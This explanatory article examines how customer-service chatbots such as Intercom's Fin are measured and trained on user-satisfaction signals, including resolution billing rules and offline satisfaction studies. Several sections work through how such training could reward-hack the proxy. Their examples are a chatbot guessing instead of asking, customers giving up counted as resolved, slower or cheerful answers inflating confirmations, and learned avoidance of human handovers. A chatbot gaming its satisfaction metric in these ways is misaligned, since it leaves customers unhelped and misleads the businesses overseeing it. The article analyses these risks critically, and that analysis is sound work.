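# Reward signals from user satisfaction in customer-service chatbots: what is optimised and what can go wrong

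## How a support chatbot learns from customer feedback

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in text or speech, usually before any employee does. Older ones followed scripts written by hand. Many newer ones search the company's help articles for passages that fit the question, then use a large language model to write an answer from them. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce the next words of a reply. Researchers class customer-service chatbots as task-oriented dialogue systems, which *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) defines as systems meant to help a user solve a specific task as efficiently as possible.

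Intercom, the company behind the chatbot Fin, claimed in *Announcing Fin Apex* that Fin resolved almost two million customer issues a week. (Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the company in September.) No staff could read that many conversations, so companies judge their chatbots largely by customers' feedback and behaviour.

### The signals one conversation leaves

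In an invented example, a customer finds two charges for one month's subscription on her card statement, opens the chat, and types "charged twice". The chatbot offers three topics, and she clicks "Duplicate payment". It says the second charge is a temporary hold that the bank will release within five days, then asks "Did this solve your problem?" She answers "yes", gives four stars out of five in the survey, and closes the window. On the sixth day the second charge is still there, so she returns to the chat, asks for a person, and is transferred to one.

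| Signal | Who produces it, and when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Click on a suggested topic | The customer, early in the conversation | Whether the topic helped; no click exists when the chatbot answers directly |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Did this solve your problem?" | The customer, just after the answer | Everyone who skips the question; anything that goes wrong later |
| Satisfaction score (CSAT), a rating in a closing survey | The customer, after the conversation | Whether the problem is gone: a correct refusal can score badly and a friendly wrong answer well |
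| Silence | The customer leaves, and the company's software interprets the absence | Why the customer left |
| Request for a human, leading to escalation (transfer to a human agent) | The customer, at any point | Whether the chatbot failed or the problem needed a person from the start |
| Repeat contact | The customer, hours or days later, if the company links the two conversations | Customers who gave up or went elsewhere; whether the second problem is the same one |

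Clicks are plentiful but are the least informative signal. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft support bot that recorded clicks, survey answers and escalations. The team chose not to optimise for clicks alone because a click has no value to the business. Survey answers are much closer to what a company wants to know, but *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) reports that most users of the same bot never gave one. Survey answers can also come too early. The customer with two charges answered honestly, but five days before she could have known the outcome.

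Customers often give feedback by typing a reply rather than pressing a button, and a second program has to decide whether the reply means "yes". Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) describes an error in this step. The chatbot told a customer that only human staff could unlock a card, offered to fetch someone, and then asked whether that was what the customer was looking for. The customer replied "Yes please", and the classifier then in use recorded positive feedback, although the customer was plainly accepting the offer of a human. When Intercom had a different language model judge 5,000 replies, that model agreed with about 86% of the classifier's "positive" labels. This figure measures agreement between two programs and is weaker evidence of what the customers meant.

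Silence needs even more interpretation. Intercom counts a conversation as an assumed resolution when the customer leaves without giving feedback or escalating, and as a confirmed resolution when the customer says the answer helped. If the woman had closed the window one message earlier, her unsolved problem would still have counted as solved, but as an assumed resolution. Escalation, by contrast, can look like a failure even when it helps the customer. It costs the company money, since a person has to take over, and it may be a sign of a bad answer, but for the customer with the locked card it was the only route to a solution.

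Only the woman's repeat contact could have corrected her first "yes", and repeat contact is the easiest signal to lose. Sajeev and colleagues treated every session independently, so a returning user counted as a new one. Under that rule, her two contacts would be recorded as a success on day one and an unrelated escalation on day six.

### Reinforcement learning in plain words

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries things, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques*, a guide for developers, describes the loop for language models as defining success, generating attempts, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

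A chatbot's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next, and each choice is called an action. In the service chatbot that Wu, Li and colleagues built (*Evidence-in-the-Loop*, 2026), the possible actions are answering, asking a clarifying question and handing over to a human. In other systems, an action is the entire wording of a reply. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward signal.

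For the part of Microsoft's bot that decides what a customer is asking about, the first reward signal was as simple as it could be: +1 for a "yes" and −1 for a "no", with unanswered surveys left out of the training data. If *p* is the share of "yes" among the answers, the average reward is

$$p \cdot (+1) + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1.$$

That share is also the problem resolution rate, the number of "yes" answers divided by all answers given, so raising the average reward means raising the problem resolution rate. Neither measure includes customers who didn't answer.

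A chatbot can also be trained on a reward signal that doesn't come from customers. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) trains a service model on a weighted sum of graded components, including dialogue quality, compliance with company policy and correct use of software tools, with deductions for invented facts and excessive length. Such a score has its own weaknesses, but the model cannot raise it directly by flattering customers.

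#### Exploration

A company sees feedback only on the action its chatbot took. If the chatbot did not offer a customer an immediate refund, nobody can tell how she would have answered if it had. A learning policy must therefore sometimes choose an action that does not currently look best, which is called exploration.

Sajeev and colleagues used a method called Thompson sampling to decide which help topics to suggest. In the part that learns from surveys, the program counts the "yes" and "no" answers for each topic and draws a plausible success rate at random from a probability curve, Beta(yes + 1, no + 1). A topic with eight "yes" answers and two "no" has a curve with an average of 0.75. A new topic with a single "yes" has an average of 0.67, but its curve is about twice as wide, so its draw will sometimes be higher and customers will see the new topic first. As answers accumulate, the curves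 narrow and the program automatically experiments less.

Exploration needs limits because the subjects of these experiments are people with real problems. Karampatziakis and colleagues kept business rules that the learning component could never break. One of the most important was that a customer who asks for a human must get one.

#### Credit assignment and the contextual bandit

The chatbot made several choices before the woman answered "yes": which topics to show, which article to draw on, and how to explain the hold. Working out which of these choices led to the reward is called credit assignment. It gets harder with every turn in the conversation, and doing it properly takes a great many conversations.

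Microsoft's team avoided the problem of working out which steps in a conversation led to the survey answer by using a contextual bandit, a one-step form of reinforcement learning in which the system observes the situation, chooses one action and receives one reward. Even when a long exchange separated the action from the survey, the team credited the answer to that action and treated everything in between as noise. Karampatziakis and colleagues acknowledge that this was a simplification to let them get started. For language models that fail over long, multi-step tasks, NVIDIA's guide recommends scoring the whole attempt. This avoids choosing a single action in advance, but the training method must still determine which steps mattered.

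Neither approach by itself captures what happens on day six. A reward computed when the chat closes does not reflect a charge that later fails to disappear, unless the company links the customer's second contact to the first conversation.

#### The reward model

Most conversations end without a survey answer, and a training system may also need scores for replies that no customer has read. A reward model, which is trained to predict the reward signal, supplies the missing scores.

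Karampatziakis and colleagues fitted a simple model to conversations where customers had answered the feedback question, using clues such as whether the customer had clicked "None of the above". They then used its predictions in place of the missing answers. They advised against using escalation as a clue, even though it predicts the answer well, because it is probably a result of the bad experience. Training on the filled-in rewards worked better on held-out data than training on the raw answers. They said it was unclear whether the answers were missing at random, so the majority who did not answer may differ from the customers whose answers were used to fit the model.

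Much larger systems now use the same idea. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for instance, uses a reward model that predicts whether a user will leave a "Love" reaction on a general assistant's message.

### Four uses of the same survey answer

A company can use a customer's "yes" in several ways, some of which change the chatbot much more than others.

A company can report the feedback it collects. Intercom's main metric is resolution rate, and because it charges $0.99 per resolution, the number of resolutions also determines how much it bills. Reporting does not itself change the chatbot's replies. A bad month may prompt managers to act, but they decide how.

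A company can use customer feedback to look for faults through offline analysis, which studies feedback already collected without changing how the chatbot behaves. If many customers answer "no" on the survey after asking about refunds, staff know to read those conversations. The later steps can rely on reviewers' judgements instead of customers' ratings. Wu and colleagues replayed old conversations and had people and AI reviewers locate the step that failed. On 309 customer questions, the right help article was among the top fifty candidates 96.76% of the time but in first place only 56.31% of the time. Swapping in a different language model moved final accuracy by less than one percentage point. The fault lay in the ranking, so they retrained that step. Such findings do lead to changes in the chatbot, and some of the corrected failures become training examples, but only after a reviewer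 has examined them.

A company can use customer feedback to choose between two versions of its chatbot. In an A/B test, it assigns customers at random to one version or the other and compares the results. OpenAI describes Intercom running such tests on resolution rates and customer satisfaction when it considered moving from the language model GPT‑4 to GPT‑4.1. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) reports a 14-day test in which a new customer-service model improved user satisfaction and sent fewer people to human agents than a system that looked up stock answers. The chatbot's behaviour changes all at once, when the company adopts the winner, and the company can choose only from versions that engineers have already built. But if it keeps the higher-scoring version at every release, it pushes the chatbot towards higher scores much as training would, only more slowly. Fin advertises a gain of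 this kind between releases, with 8.6% more confirmed resolutions for its Apex 2.0 model than for Apex 1.0.

A company can also train its chatbot on customer feedback. This is the most direct use of the feedback, because it changes the model itself without anyone having to approve each change. One part of Microsoft's bot gathered clicks and survey answers every four hours and deployed its updated model with automated monitoring but no human review. More recently, Fin announced that it would train its own models to learn from successful resolutions, starting with how the chatbot finds and ranks help articles. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that the company had built reinforcement learning systems "grounded in real resolution outcomes". That phrase does not specify whether a customer's silence counts as such an outcome.

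Feedback can also steer a chatbot without retraining. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model plays a service agent. The model receives a memory of past conversations, with the success rate of each available action. A conversation counts as a success if its satisfaction score is 90 or more. The memory changes the model's choices without changing the model, and this affects the customer about as directly as training would.

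### When does a higher score mean more help?

Microsoft used the answer to one survey question as the headline metric, the main criterion in A/B tests and the training reward. The headline metric and the reward counted answers slightly differently. A customer who said "no" and later "yes" in one session counted as a single success in the headline metric, but as one failure and one success in training. Using one signal for all three purposes is convenient, but it removes an independent check. If training produced a chatbot that collected more "yes" answers without solving more problems, the A/B test would favour it and the headline metric would improve.

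The survey answer is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters, and the two can diverge without anyone intending it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a chatbot raises its reward signal through behaviour that does not serve the signal's purpose. But a change in who answers the survey can also make the signal misleading. Suppose an old version handles 1,000 conversations, 300 customers answer, and 240 of them say "yes". A new version handles another 1,000, 200 customers answer, and 170 say "yes". The problem resolution rate has risen from 80% to 85% and the average reward from 0.6 to 0.7, but the number of customers who reported a solved problem has fallen by 70. The additional 100 customers who did not answer may have been content and seen no reason to reply, or they may have left in disgust. The resolution rate is the same in either case, so any evidence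 about these systems must be examined for when a rise in the signal means that the chatbot helped more customers.

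## What companies count as a resolved conversation

A resolution rate depends on which conversations count as resolved and which are included in the total. Intercom and Zendesk, another seller of customer-service software, each define what counts as a resolution and charge per resolution. The definition therefore affects both how good the chatbot looks and how much a business pays for it.

### Intercom's rules

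Intercom counts a resolution only if Fin has given an actual answer, so a reply to "hello" does not qualify. It charges the business $0.99 whether the resolution is confirmed (the customer says the answer helped) or assumed (the customer leaves without saying anything more). A dissatisfied customer can prevent the charge by typing "No", but if they just close the window, the business still pays. Intercom tells businesses this and advises them to have Fin hand over to a person whenever it detects frustration, but Fin can only detect frustration that the customer has put into words.

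Whether Intercom counts a resolution also depends on the type of message Fin sent last. If the customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and charges nothing, but if the customer doesn't reply to a guessed answer, Intercom counts a resolution. A chatbot trained to raise this count would do better by guessing than by asking whenever the customer was about to leave anyway.

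Some businesses have Fin collect details before it transfers a customer to a person. If a customer asks for a person, is asked for details and then stops replying, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This conflicts with a statement elsewhere in the same pricing guide that Intercom does not charge when a customer has explicitly asked for a human.

If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the resolution and the charge, even if the return falls in a later billing period. For customers who start a new conversation, Fin's guide *Reporting metrics & attributes* lists a separate recontact rate, measured over 24, 48 or 72 hours. The rate is easy to misread because its denominator is all conversations, including those Fin never resolved. Suppose a business has 1,000 conversations, Fin resolves 500 of them, and 50 of those customers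 start a new conversation within a day. The 24-hour recontact rate is 5%, although 10% of the resolved conversations were followed by a new one.

Intercom also recently changed the denominator of the resolution rate itself. The old version divided resolutions by every conversation in which Fin took an active part. The new version leaves out "constrained" conversations, in which Fin had no opportunity to resolve anything, for example because the business had told it to send that topic straight to staff. Suppose Fin is active in 1,000 conversations, 200 of them constrained, and resolves 480. Then

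$$\text{old rate} = \frac{480}{1000} = 48\%, \qquad \text{new rate} = \frac{480}{1000-200} = 60\%,$$

although no customer has had a different experience.

The change has a good argument behind it, since a transfer that the business ordered is not the chatbot's failure. But constrained conversations also include those in which the customer asks for a person before stating a question, and some of these customers may do so because the chatbot failed them last time. Their conversations counted against Fin in the old rate and are left out of the new one. Fin also reports an automation rate, which is the number of conversations Fin resolved divided by all support conversations. Excluding conversations from the resolution rate does not raise the automation rate, so the automation rate is safer for comparing one year with another.

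### Zendesk's rules

If a customer does not follow up within 72 hours of the chatbot's answer, Zendesk uses a large language model to assess from the conversation whether the chatbot satisfactorily resolved the request. If the conversation passes, Zendesk records a verified resolution and deducts it from the business's resolution allowance. If it fails, Zendesk records a contained resolution, which does not use the allowance. Assisted escalations, in which the chatbot may gather some information before a human agent takes over, do not use the allowance either.

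Zendesk introduced these tiers on 18 May 2026. Under its earlier rules, it did not count a conversation that failed the check as automated. It still does not charge for such a conversation, but now calls it a "contained resolution", so a business that adds up its verified and contained resolutions will report a higher total than before for the same service. The earlier rules also provided a useful safeguard by letting staff open a conversation that had passed and read an explanation of why.

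The 72-hour wait identifies customers who come back quickly, and the language model may detect an answer to the wrong question. But the model evaluates only the text of the conversation. If a chatbot promises a refund that never arrives, and the customer does not write back within three days, the conversation looks resolved.

### A customer who gives up

Suppose a customer writes that his parcel has not arrived, although the tracking page shows it as delivered. The chatbot advises him to ask his neighbours and wait two days. He has already done both, so he closes the window and buys the item elsewhere.

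Under Intercom's rules this is an assumed resolution, because Fin gave an answer and he asked for nothing more. The business pays $0.99. Under Zendesk's rules, the language model evaluates the conversation after three days and finds a clear question followed by a polite, relevant answer. If it classifies the advice as a solution, the business uses up one resolution from its allowance. If it detects that nobody found the parcel, the conversation counts as contained rather than resolved. Only Zendesk's method could therefore catch this failure, and whether it does depends on how well the model infers what the conversation leaves unstated.

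The result changes if the man does something else after the chatbot's answer.

| What the man does | Intercom | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves and never returns | Assumed resolution, $0.99 | Verified or contained, depending on the language model |
| Asks for a person and reaches one | Escalation, no charge | Assisted escalation, nothing drawn from the allowance |
| Returns to the same conversation for help after two days | Intercom removes the resolution and the charge | The return falls within the 72-hour wait, so there is no resolution to verify |
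| Returns to the same conversation for help after six days | Intercom removes the resolution and the charge | The return comes after the check |

The woman with two charges on her card statement came back on the sixth day. Intercom would remove the resolution if she reopened her old conversation, but if she started a new one, she would fall outside all three of its recontact windows. The man's decision to shop elsewhere cannot affect either company's count.

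### What payment per resolution rewards

Payment per resolution appeals to buyers because the vendor bears the cost of most visible failures, whereas a business that paid for every conversation would also pay for the ones its own staff had to finish. The vendor therefore has a direct financial reason to make the chatbot solve more problems.

Intercom has the same financial reason to make more customers leave quietly as it has to help more of them. On a million conversations, a rise of two percentage points in its resolution rate means 20,000 more resolutions and $19,800 more revenue, whether those customers got help or gave up. Offering a customer a human agent can mean that Intercom isn't paid for the conversation.

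Intercom has partly changed this by charging for "outcomes", a broader category than resolutions. It presented the change as a more accurate definition of value. One new outcome is a handover to staff at the end of a Procedure, a set of steps the business writes for Fin to follow. This costs $0.99, the same as a resolution, so Intercom no longer loses money when a person takes over in these conversations. The business pays for a handover if the instruction to hand over is part of a Procedure, but not if it is part of the general escalation rules.

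A vendor that cheats its clients also risks losing them. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, made a similar argument to Anthropic, whose language models Intercom uses. He said Intercom never wanted to build a "deflection engine", a chatbot that keeps customers away from staff without helping them, and that truly resolving questions was better in the long run. The pricing gives Intercom a motive to let customers give up, but this is not evidence that it tuned Fin to make them do so.

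### Should silence count?

Businesses have complained that assumed resolutions overstate how many conversations Fin resolves. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's own forum, a user called bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of support requests. Fin had been involved in 40, and Intercom marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved by Fin. According to bosbeest, Fin had not solved nine of those 16, which leaves seven resolutions out of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, which does not match its own counts). Bosbeest wrote that the labels made Intercom's reports useless to the business and that staff had no apparent way to correct them.

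At an event on 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that it would no longer charge for a conversation if staff replied after Fin. In its answer to bosbeest, it withdrew the promise and said the announcement had been a mistake. The test is whether the customer asks for more help, whatever the staff do. Intercom apologised and said it was considering changes to how it measured resolutions. Its current rules still count a conversation as resolved when staff join after Fin's answer, provided the customer has not asked for more help.

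bosbeest suspected that someone at Intercom had feared abuse. The fear would not be absurd, because under the promised rule a business could have avoided every charge by having staff send a short closing message. Forty requests from one dissatisfied business, judged by that business, cannot show how often assumed resolutions are wrong across Fin's clients. They do show that the error can affect more than half of the conversations marked as resolved.

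The argument for counting silence as a resolution is that people who get what they came for tend to leave, and few of them thank a chatbot or fill in a survey. Reid made this argument in February 2026 on the podcast Chain of Thought, where he called assumed resolutions "soft" and confirmed ones "hard". He put hard resolutions at 30 to 40%, but gave two descriptions of what that was a percentage of. If he meant 30 to 40 hard resolutions for every 100 soft ones, silence accounts for 71 to 77% of all resolutions. If he meant 30 to 40% of Fin's answers, and Fin resolves about 70% of conversations, silence accounts for roughly half. On either reading, counting only confirmed resolutions would leave out much of Fin's useful work.

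If the vendor were paid only when customers confirmed that their issue was resolved, it would profit from pestering them until they said "yes". When another forum member suggested steering customers towards an explicit reply, bosbeest objected that this was error-prone and not the job of support staff.

Intercom addresses the problem by tracking both kinds of resolution when it tests a new model on live conversations. Reid told Chain of Thought that assumed resolutions should go up, confirmed resolutions should not go down, and the ratio between them should stay roughly constant. The third condition can fail even when the first two are met. For example, suppose an old version produces 450 assumed and 150 confirmed resolutions per 1,000 conversations, and a new version produces 510 and 150. The resolution rate has risen from 60% to 66% and confirmations have not fallen. But there are now 3.4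 assumed resolutions for each confirmed one, up from 3.0, and the 60 extra customers may have given up. The higher ratio gives the company a reason to investigate those cases before it releases the new version.

This check relies on customers' confirmations, which depend on more than the quality of help. Reid said that Intercom's tests almost always show more resolutions, including more confirmed ones, when Fin replies more slowly, but he gave no figures. His explanation was that customers may think the chatbot has done more work. A longer answer also takes longer to produce, so the delay alone can make it look more helpful than a short one. If Reid is right, a company can get more customers to confirm that an answer helped without improving the answer.

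### What Intercom trains Fin on

The most detailed public account of Fin's training comes from the same interview, which took place before Intercom released its own answering model, Apex. Reid told Chain of Thought that Intercom had built a "resolution model" to judge whether an answer had sufficiently resolved the customer's question. This is a reward model, and its output feeds into reinforcement learning together with measures of style, such as the length of an answer and its use of bullet points, and with scores from other language models acting as judges. If Intercom simply adds these up, the reward signal has the form

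$$R = w_1 R_{\text{resolution}} + w_2 R_{\text{style}} + w_3 R_{\text{judges}},$$

where each weight *w* sets how much a component counts. Reid gave neither the weights nor the method of combination. Nor did he specify whether the resolution model learned from confirmed resolutions alone or from silence too. The difference matters a great deal. A model that learned to treat silence as success would give high scores to answers after which customers leave, and the chatbot would then learn to write such answers.

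Fin AI Group, Intercom's research team, lists a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) among those it works on. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program scores each one and compares it with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here *rᵢ* is the score of one answer, *r̄* is the group's average and σ is the spread of the scores. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose every answer in a group would have solved the problem, but the resolution model gives slightly higher scores to those with a cheerful ending. Those answers get a positive *A*, so training makes cheerful endings more likely.

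When asked whether Intercom used confirmed resolutions for reinforcement learning, Reid said "not directly", because this training happens offline, without customers reacting to the model. Intercom then tests the finished candidate on its own test sets and in an A/B test. Customers' behaviour therefore affects the answering model twice, first through the resolution model and again when Intercom decides which candidate to keep.

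Customer feedback has a more direct effect on the part of Fin that searches for help articles. Intercom's *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (2025) explains that Fin needs this search because even advanced language models lack up-to-date knowledge. According to Reid, Intercom trains this part heavily on customers' real reactions. When a customer confirms that an answer solved the problem, the search model learns that this sort of article is good for resolving that sort of question. A bad signal can at worst lead the search model to choose the wrong article, whereas an answering model trained on the same signal could also learn to sound more convincing.

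Reid was describing methods that Intercom already used for some of its models. At the time, Fin still relied on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write answers to customers, its hardest task. Intercom therefore probably trained Apex in the same way, but Reid's account does not establish this. VentureBeat reported that Apex was trained with reinforcement learning on resolution outcomes, which is consistent with his account. Fin also says that its models learn from past Fin conversations with identifying details removed, and that it excludes several groups of businesses, including those whose data it hosts in the EU or Australia.

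Much of Intercom's other published material about Apex is marketing. In Intercom's announcement, chief executive Eoghan McCabe called the training system a "flywheel" that would keep producing better models. He also described Intercom as the only company in its field with a custom model, but a chief executive is a poor source on what his competitors train. Zendesk's rules describe what it charges for and don't show how it trains its chatbot.

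### The figures for Apex

Intercom moved nearly all of Fin's English-language chat and email conversations to Apex 1.0 in March 2026. On benchmarks that the company gave to VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of customer issues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Intercom advertises Apex's lead over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 as "2.8% higher", which is correct as a relative increase (73.1 / 71.1 = 1.028) and equals two more resolutions per hundred conversations.

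VentureBeat described these as issues "fully resolved without human intervention". Intercom's definition is weaker because it includes customers who left without saying whether their problem was solved, and the reported figures do not separate them from customers who confirmed that it was. Apex's two-point lead could therefore come from more solved problems, more customers leaving without a word, or both. Speed is unlikely to explain the lead. Apex answers 0.6 seconds faster than its nearest competitor, which should have lowered its resolution rate if slower replies really do lead to more recorded resolutions.

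According to a post by McCabe that Daily AI News republished, Apex beat the other models in production tests over six months. Live conversations are a better basis for comparison than stored questions, provided the company assigns customers to the models at random. VentureBeat gives neither the number of conversations nor a margin of error. McCabe's most striking example, a large gaming company whose resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight, is weaker evidence because it is a before-and-after comparison for a single client that Intercom chose to mention.

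Intercom also claims that Apex 1.0 produced 65% fewer hallucinations, or invented statements. VentureBeat and Fin's own site name Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the comparison model, but The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) names Sonnet 4.0, the older model that Apex replaced. A 65% cut from the older model would be less impressive if the newer one already hallucinated less. Without a starting rate, the figure could mean a fall from 3% of answers to about 1%, or from 0.3% to about 0.1%.

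The way Intercom tests for hallucinations could favour a new model. Reid told Chain of Thought that Intercom adds every hallucination a business reports to a test set. That set would mostly contain mistakes made by earlier models, and a new model might avoid those while making others that nobody has reported yet. Reid did not link the test set to the 65% figure, so this objection applies to that figure only if Intercom used the set to measure it.

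Fin reports that Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, its headline claim, and 16.5% fewer hallucinations. The resolution claim is a better one because it excludes customers who simply stopped replying. The 8.6% is again relative, so if 20% of conversations had ended in a confirmed resolution before, 21.7% would do so now. The gain also depends partly on how well Fin's software recognises a confirmation, the step that failed in the "Yes please" example.

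Fin now claims an average resolution rate of 76% across all its clients, while VentureBeat reported 67% in March. The newer figure could be higher because of better models, a different mix of clients or the smaller denominator. The two are comparable only if the company calculated them the same way.

Intercom declined to tell VentureBeat which openly available model Apex 1.0 is based on, citing competition. Its public accounts of Apex also omit the reward formula and the exact share of resolutions that are assumed because the customer didn't reply. The product page for Apex 2.0 cites no outside check of the results. The share of assumed resolutions would be the easiest of these to publish, since Fin already counts them separately from confirmed ones in its reports to each business.

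## What analysis of past conversations can show

A company can search a year of chat logs for what satisfied customers' conversations had in common. This offline analysis does not disturb customers, because the conversations are already over. But the logs contain only the replies the chatbot gave and the ratings customers chose to leave.

### What predicts satisfaction

The best-known method is much older than today's chatbots. In the 1990s, two researchers compared two telephone agents that gave out train times. One asked callers to confirm each detail, while the other simply worked what it had heard into its next question. The careful agent completed more enquiries, but its calls took about twice as long, and the comparison gave no way to tell which mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed letting callers' satisfaction ratings decide. Their formula is

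$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i).$$

Here κ measures task success, from 0 (the agent and caller exchange the right details no more often than by chance) to 1 (they always do). Each *c* is a cost, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. The function 𝒩 puts all the measures on one scale by subtracting from each its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Linear regression finds the weights α and *w* that best reproduce the callers' ratings.

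Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with sixteen invented callers. Regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The careful agent had the better average task success (0.83 against 0.66) but needed far more repairs (27 against about 10), so it scored −0.44 and the other agent scored +0.44. The gap fell just short of statistical significance, and the formula explained 92% of the variation in satisfaction only in made-up data. Still, the example shows that an agent can get more journeys wrong and score higher, because the method defines good performance as whatever goes with satisfied callers.

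A test with real people followed when Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, applied the method to ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. In 219 calls, 73 people carried out set tasks, such as finding out when and where a meeting would take place, and then filled in a survey. The regression gave

$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn\%} + 0.15\,\text{Rejection\%}.$$

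Comp is whether the caller reported completing the task, MRS is how well ELVIS recognised speech, BargeIn% is how often the caller interrupted, and Rejection% is how often ELVIS replied that it had not understood. Together they explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, leaving most of it unexplained. They explained about as much (38%) on calls that were not used to fit the formula, which suggests that the pattern was real for these users and tasks.

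Comp records only what callers believed. Callers also had to write down the information they had found, which would have allowed an objective check, but Walker used the callers' judgement because earlier results suggested that it predicted satisfaction better. This makes it harder to use satisfaction as a measure of solved problems, because customers can be mistaken. The woman with two charges on her card statement believed her problem was solved when she answered the survey.

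The weights are hard to interpret. Speech recognition has the largest, but one of the survey questions that made up the satisfaction score was whether ELVIS had understood the caller. Callers gave lower ratings to the version of ELVIS with twice the rejection rate (25.0 points against 28.9), yet rejections have a positive weight of 0.15. Taken literally, that weight would lead a designer to make the system tell callers more often that it had not understood them. But the weight applies only when the other three measures stay the same, and the regression cannot cleanly separate rejections from the recognition score because rejections are also used to calculate that score.

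Walker and colleagues warned against applying a formula to other agents or tasks without checking it. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2016), in *Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation*, objected that each new system needs its own weights and therefore its own round of callers and questionnaires. Task success is also harder to measure in customer service. Walker and colleagues could check the callers' answers because they knew when the meeting was, but a support log does not record whether the bank released the hold.

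### Predicting satisfaction turn by turn

A rating for a whole conversation comes too late to improve it. If a company could estimate satisfaction after every reply, it could bring in a human agent while the customer was still there.

Ultes and colleagues used 200 recorded calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. Three graduate students with some experience of such systems listened to the calls and scored each of 4,885 exchanges from 1 to 5, putting themselves in the caller's place. They agreed moderately well (κ = 0.54, corrected for chance). Such ratings have a rank correlation of 0.66 with users' own satisfaction, so an outsider's rating is related to the customer's satisfaction but cannot replace it.

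The program then had to predict the raters' scores from measurements that the phone system logged automatically. Averaged over the five possible scores, it correctly identified 49.5% of cases when it looked back over three exchanges and 54.9% when it looked back over nine, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing only the latest exchange's measurements made almost no difference, partly because the raters were judging the whole call so far. Even so, this result is a reason not to assume that the last reply caused a bad score.

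Few companies can pay people to rate every exchange. In *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021) estimated satisfaction at each turn using only customers' ratings of whole sessions. They treated this as a reinforcement learning problem and reported better results than ordinary supervised models on data from a commercial system. They trained only the program that estimates satisfaction, not the service agent. The credit assignment problem arises again here, because a two-star rating after five replies could equally reflect a slow decline or one terrible fourth reply. A model can therefore match the session ratings without having identified the reply that caused the dissatisfaction.

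More recent work uses such predictions to choose the assistant's next response. *Reward-Driven Interaction* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in DuerOS, the voice assistant of the Chinese company Baidu. The model predicts whether the user will be satisfied with a response before the assistant delivers it. If the prediction is too low, the assistant asks a clarifying question instead. The training set had 32 million examples, too many to label by hand, so another program inferred the labels from what users did next.

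With labels like these, the model recognised only about 100 of the roughly 330 sessions that had left users dissatisfied, out of 1,000 that Shen and colleagues examined. Many of the cases it missed involved misheard speech or less common subjects. The team added two training tasks to help with both, then compared the old and new models on live traffic for two weeks. Expert annotators judged 68.4% of sampled queries satisfactory under the old model and 70.1% under the new one. With 1,000 queries per group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance, although the team presents it as a significant improvement.

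A dissatisfaction alarm that catches a third of unhappy customers may still be useful if most of its alarms are right, but counting those alarms would badly underestimate how many customers are unhappy.

### Customers who don't answer

Predictions and regressions both depend on the customers who left some sign of what they thought. In an invented example, two versions of a chatbot are equally good, and only customers' willingness to answer the survey differs. With the first version, 20% of all customers answer. With the second, the response rate is 20% among customers it helped but only 10% among those it failed to help.

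| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| "Yes" answers | 120 | 120 |
| "No" answers | 80 | 40 |
| Problem resolution rate | 60% | 75% |
| Average reward (+1 for "yes", −1 for "no") | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The second version scores much better on Microsoft's headline metric and would earn two and a half times the average reward, but it has solved no more problems than the first.

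The survey data don't show this. For the second version, the company knows of 120 solved problems and 40 unsolved ones, and the other 840 customers didn't answer. Even if everyone who answered was right, the true number of solved problems could be anything from 120 to 960. Counting "yes" answers instead of taking a percentage would correctly rate the two versions as equal here, since both have 120, but a friendlier survey prompt could distort the count too. If 30% of the helped customers answered instead of 20%, the count would rise to 180 with no change in the service.

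Customers who weren't helped may close the window because they are tired of the conversation, or may never see the survey question. Microsoft's support bot asked it after giving a final answer, but customers could request a person at any time, so someone who gave up early could leave without being surveyed.

Karampatziakis and colleagues at Microsoft used a reward model to predict missing rewards. The model's inputs included whether the customer had clicked "None of the above" and whether the bot had gone straight to a solution or first asked what the customer meant. The team left out escalation as causally dubious because they saw it as a consequence of a bad experience.

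The customer whose locked card only human staff could unlock illustrates the danger. A model that has learned that escalation usually goes with "no" would give a bad score to the conversation that got him to the right person. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to avoid transfers, even though nobody had decided to penalise them. The distinction is not sharp, however, because a click on "None of the above" is also a customer's reaction to a poor menu. The best defence of using the click is that it concerns the choice the team was trying to score, whereas a customer may escalate because of anything in the conversation.

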